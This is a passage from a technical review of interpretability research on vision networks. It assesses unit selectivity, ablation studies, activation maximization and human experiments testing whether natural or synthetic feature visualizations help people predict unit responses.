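In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared each unit's class selectivity with the effect of ablating it. They measured selectivity for each unit's best class, using the same kind of measure that gave the monarch butterfly unit a score of 0.92. If selective units matter most, removing them should do the most damage.

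Removing more selective units did not generally do more damage. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, which is close to zero. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. There was also no sign that selective units matter more in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units, or searching for the inputs that activate them most, may be misleading.

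Class selectivity is a questionable stand-in for clear top patches. An edge detector in an early layer responds to edges in every category, so its class selectivity is low, yet its visualization is clear and later layers depend on it. Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity for classes, not features.

Overall accuracy can also hide large effects on a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took an AlexNet that recognizes 365 kinds of places and removed a conv5 unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

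The bed unit was one of many that mattered to particular classes. Removing any one of more than half of the conv5 units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

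Picking out the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will do badly by chance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed random directions from the layer, a comparison subject to the same exaggeration. The largest losses for any class were smaller than when they removed single units. This independently supports the rotation experiment, without needing labelled concepts beyond the network's own classes. They also found that more selective units tended to cause larger losses in their worst-affected class, even though selectivity did not predict greater damage to overall accuracy.

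*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some mattered only for particular classes, and some did not matter at all. A small effect is hard to interpret because another unit may do the same job. If two units both detect beds, for example, removing only one of them may change nothing.

### Training networks without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

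$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\bar S$$

where $\bar S$ is the average class selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selective units and a positive one rewards them.

| Network and images | Change in selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | About 2% lower |
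| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Lower | Over 2% higher |
| All networks tested | Higher | Significantly lower |

Leavitt and Morcos found that selectivity had fallen in combinations of units too, even in the most selective combinations they could find, which suggests that the networks had not simply moved it there from single units. So a network can classify images well even when no unit or simple combination of units strongly favours one class. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity in single units may mislead researchers trying to understand networks.

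This conclusion is too strong when the goal is to describe a given filter. The experiment shows that training can produce a good network without class-selective units, but an ordinary AlexNet has them, and its recognition of bedrooms depends on one. To understand that AlexNet, we need to know what its bed unit does, even if a different network could perform well without one.

The result also leaves selectivity for simpler features untested. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units strongly selective for one edge orientation harmed accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones. First-layer pictures show something much closer to edge orientation than to object class.

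## Whether the pictures help people predict a response

Whether we study a single unit or a direction, someone has to look at its top patches and work out what it responds to. The fifth premise is that viewers get this right. There is no list of correct descriptions to check their answers against, so researchers can ask them to make predictions instead. Someone who understands a unit should be able to tell which of two new images activates it more. The experiments that test this also compare photographs with synthetic images, the main alternative.

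### Activation maximization

Activation maximization makes an image for a unit instead of searching for one. It starts from an image $x_0$, usually random noise, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation $a$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_t}$$

The gradient gives the effect of each pixel on the activation, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The network's weights stay fixed.

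As long as a first-layer filter is active, the gradient is its list of weights $w$, so every step adds a little more of $w$ to the image. The image starts to look like the picture of the weights, but its contrast grows without limit. To prevent this, we can subtract a penalty $R(x)$, called a *regularizer*, from the activation. With $R(x)=\lambda\|x\|^2$, which penalizes contrast, the best image is $w/(2\lambda)$.

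Higher layers need regularizers for another reason. Without them, the result is usually the fine-grained noise mentioned earlier. Nguyen and colleagues list many remedies, some of which penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image slightly at each step. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after such changes. Even then, an image for "bell pepper" may have pieces of pepper scattered across it. Different random starts also tend to produce similar images, so a varied set requires an extra term that rewards differences.

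Supporters of activation maximization say that it isolates what causes a response, whereas photographs also show whatever tends to accompany the cause. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* repeats this claim. If a unit responds only to branches, nothing in the gradient would add a bird to the image. Similarly, the top patches for the single-pixel filter described earlier are bright all the way across, but activation maximization with the contrast penalty brightens only the middle pixel.

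But the claim depends on the regularizer. Suppose we penalize improbable patches instead of high contrast. For Gaussian patches with covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is $\lambda\,x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$. Setting the gradient of $w\cdot x-\lambda\,x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$ to zero gives

$$x^{*}=\frac{\Sigma w}{2\lambda}$$

The retrieved patches had the same pattern, including the bright outer pixels. A regularizer that makes pictures look more natural can therefore bring back the correlations that activation maximization otherwise avoids.

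### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well ImageNet photographs and synthetic images help people predict the activations of units in InceptionV1. A unit's activation here is the average over its whole feature map. Participants saw reference images of one kind for a unit, usually nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

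| Reference images | Participants | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strong | 23 | 73% | 65% |

Without reference images, participants performed close to chance, so both kinds of picture help. Photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, help more. When participants answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. The size of the accuracy gap is uncertain because accuracy with synthetic images differed by ten points between the two experiments.

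People who knew convolutional networks well did not perform significantly better than others. Performance also did not differ significantly between randomly chosen units and units that researchers had picked as especially interpretable. That comparison had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a small difference.

The photographs had one advantage, because the images to choose between were also photographs. A synthetic image could show exactly what a unit responds to but be hard to compare with a photograph. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to prefer photographs as references, but it doesn't establish which kind of picture is more accurate.

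The task was also easy by design, because one photograph came from those that activate the unit most and the other from those that activate it least. People can often choose correctly between two such photographs even if their description of the unit is wrong. For example, someone who thought AlexNet's unit 1199 detected monarch butterflies would nearly always choose correctly, but would be wrong about most of the images that activate it. The 92% is therefore closer to an upper limit on people's understanding than to a typical value.

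Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made the choice harder for units in two 50-layer ResNets. The reference images still came from the extremes of the unit's activations, but the more activating of the two new photographs was only at the 99th percentile. This is still a strong response, since only about 12,000 photographs in a dataset of 1.2 million would activate the unit more. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic.

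The drop could mean that viewers misread the top patches, or that the top patches don't represent those that produce slightly weaker responses. Zimmermann and colleagues favour the first explanation. They found that the distribution of each unit's activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, so they expect strong and slightly weaker responses to reflect similar behaviour. But a unit could have the same smooth distribution even if it responded to snow at high activations and dogs at lower ones.

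### Choosing between two occlusions

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used occlusion to test the claim about causes directly. They took photographs that strongly activate an InceptionV1 unit and made two copies of each. In one copy, a 90×90-pixel square covered the area where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, the area where it lowered the activation least. Participants looked at nine reference images and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. The study involved 323 crowd workers, and two of the researchers also did the task as experts.

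| Reference images | Crowd workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs | 66–67% |
| Photographs and synthetic images together | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The experts were only 1 to 6 points better. Accuracy was significantly lower without reference images than in every other condition, but it did not differ significantly among the four kinds of reference image. Synthetic images had no advantage here, though they should have had one if they isolate causes.

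The gain from pictures is much smaller than in the earlier task, partly because both copies show the same photograph, so participants have to distinguish what causes the response from what often appears with it. Suppose a unit responds only to branches, and nearly all its top photographs show birds on branches. In the earlier task, someone who thinks it responds to birds will still correctly choose a bird on a branch over an empty beach. But if one copy hides the bird and the other hides the branch, the same person will wrongly choose the copy with the visible bird.

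People can also do fairly well on this task without knowing anything about the unit, because covering a photograph's main object usually affects the response more than covering a patch of sky. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two simple rules that ignore the reference images. Choosing the copy that leaves more of the main object visible was right about 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covers a less varied area.

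We can roughly correct for this. Suppose the pictures give participants the answer in a share $k$ of trials, and in the rest they do as well as they would without pictures, with accuracy $g$. Their total accuracy is then $A=k+(1-k)g$, so

$$k=\frac{A-g}{1-g}$$

If we take $g$ as 0.5 in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, $k$ is 0.84 for photographs and 0.64 for synthetic images. In the occlusion task, $g$ is 0.6 and $k$ is only about 0.18.

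Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had clearly different effects on the activation, so some pairs were probably close to ties. Each square also covers about 16% of an image 224 pixels wide, so it could hide a bird and part of its branch together. People did well on a few units, including one that seems to respond to yellow and black, but were near chance or just above it on most.

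### Larger and newer networks

Newer networks might be easier to understand than InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) for two reasons. A larger network has more units, so it may need less superposition. Networks trained on more images also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they use features that people recognize.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this with nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They chose 84 units at random from each network, repeated the easy version of the two-photograph task, and collected over 130,000 responses.

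Network size made no practical difference to how well people predicted responses. With photographs as references, their accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks, and it was lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, than for GoogLeNet. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in every network where the researchers compared them, including a ResNet trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. However, that ResNet's synthetic images were significantly more helpful than an ordinary ResNet's.

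An average over random units could hide changes in opposite directions. For example, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* found a growing difference between shared units and the rest. The two sets of results are compatible but not directly comparable, because that study had no human judges and tested much larger transformers.

### Replacing the judges with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel wrote a program that does the two-photograph task (*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, 2024). It uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its developers had adjusted to match human judgments.

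Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating reference images and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones. For a new photograph $q$, let $s(q,E)$ be its average similarity to the images in a set $E$. The program calculates

$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-)$$

for both photographs and favours the one with the higher value. If the more activating photograph $q^+$ has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the less activating one $q^-$ has 0.4 and 0.35, the differences are 0.3 and 0.05, so the program favours the right one. The probability of a correct choice is

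$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\alpha$ controls how confident the program is. A unit's *Machine Interpretability Score* is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs. The only value that Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to human data was $\alpha$, using 5% of the units that people had already judged.

The score matches human performance well. Across units, its correlation with people's accuracy is 0.80, and random variation in that accuracy limits any measure to about 0.82. In a stricter test, the program selected units that nobody had judged yet from GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, taking the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. New participants did better than usual on the high-scoring units and worse than usual on the low-scoring ones.

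Zimmermann and colleagues next scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.55. Most of the differences between networks came from a group of units that scored close to chance. In a first trial with sparse autoencoders, the features were no easier to interpret than the original units.

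One ResNet-50's average score also changed during training, jumping to about 0.93 after the first pass through the images and then declining while the network's accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize.

A unit can get a high score without people understanding what it does. The program only checks whether images at the same end of a unit's range look alike, and doesn't identify what causes the response. The images can look alike even when the unit has learned nothing. The ResNet-50 scored above chance before training, apparently because its random units were sensitive to colour. The score is best seen as an automated substitute for the easy human task, with the same limits.

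### Answers by elimination

One of those limits is that people can choose correctly by ruling out the wrong photograph. If the weakly activating references all show corn, a participant can reject a new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* measures this effect in two of the nine networks by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal little about the unit.

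| | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative strong references | 60% | 54% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |

The ResNet looks easier to interpret when judged by raw accuracy, but the order reverses after subtracting the accuracy people achieve by elimination. Small differences between networks in the earlier study are therefore unreliable. The automatic score probably has the same problem, since $\Delta$ also depends on similarity to the weakly activating images.

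*Capability ≠ Interpretability* tests whether people can predict where a feature will respond within a single photograph, instead of asking them to choose between photographs. Participants saw a feature's top nine photographs with heatmaps of where it responds, along with a synthetic image. They clicked where they thought the feature would respond in a new photograph. A click scored 50 if the response at that point was average and 100 if it was the strongest in the photograph. In a separate task, participants described features in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers.

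| Network | Training | Location score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |

People could predict fairly well where features respond in all six networks, but the four newer general-purpose models scored lower than ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled images. A network's performance on other visual tasks did not predict its score. Networks whose features respond in small, well-defined areas scored higher, but with only six networks, this correlation is suggestive at most.

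Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about DINOv2, the network for which they were worst at predicting locations. They also agreed with one another less when describing its features than they did for any other network.

### More natural synthetic images

The human experiments with synthetic images all used a method from 2017 or adaptations of it, and newer methods give much clearer pictures. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* builds images from waves of different frequencies instead of separate pixels, which reduces noise. Its pictures for MobileNet, a small convolutional network, show edges in early layers, then honeycombs and spirals, and then fur and eyes. Its pictures for a vision transformer are more diffuse. All of these pictures were judged by eye.

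*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximization with matching activation distributions. It takes the image patches that activate a unit most and records the distribution of activations they produce in several earlier layers. It then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have similar distributions. To leave out the background, it gives more weight to activations that are relevant to the unit.

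VITAL's pictures are far easier to recognize than those made by MACO, a recent form of activation maximization. For the output units of a ResNet-50, CLIP correctly classified 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of MACO's, and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's pictures of inner units as better matches for the units' top patches.

That rating is nearly circular, because VITAL uses top patches as its target. If those patches misrepresent the unit, the synthetic picture probably will too. Görgün and colleagues also ran a simple multiple-choice study, using the protocol from earlier work on MACO, and VITAL did best there too.

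Other methods use an image generator to keep the results realistic. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt for Stable Diffusion until the resulting image strongly activates the chosen units. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximization to features inside such generators. It starts from an image made with the feature turned up, then adjusts the generator's compressed version of that image. Görgün and colleagues warn that it is unclear which parts of a picture made with a generator reflect the network under study and which come from the generator.

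Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim for typical images that activate a feature instead of the most extreme one. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a natural image and $s(x)$ is the feature's activation, they sample from

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours stronger activations. An image generator supplies the approximation to $p$. Compared with all other distributions that have the same average activation, $q$ is the closest to natural images. Zhou and colleagues object to methods that work through text prompts, since many features respond to details that are hard to put into words.

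For a first-layer filter with $s(x)=w\cdot x$, if patches are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, then $q$ is also Gaussian and its average patch is $\beta\Sigma w$. This is the same pattern as in the retrieved patches. Sampling from a generator can supply examples that a dataset lacks, but it doesn't show whether a unit responds to the bird or the branch. Zhou and colleagues note that favouring natural images may hide unnatural patterns that affect the network's response.

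They asked four people to look at sets of images generated for 100 features and rate from 1 to 4 how clearly each set showed a shared idea. Their method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO. The ratings measure how clear the pictures seem, and the DINOv2 results are a reason not to treat this as evidence that people can predict responses correctly. A network can even be altered so that its synthetic pictures mislead viewers.
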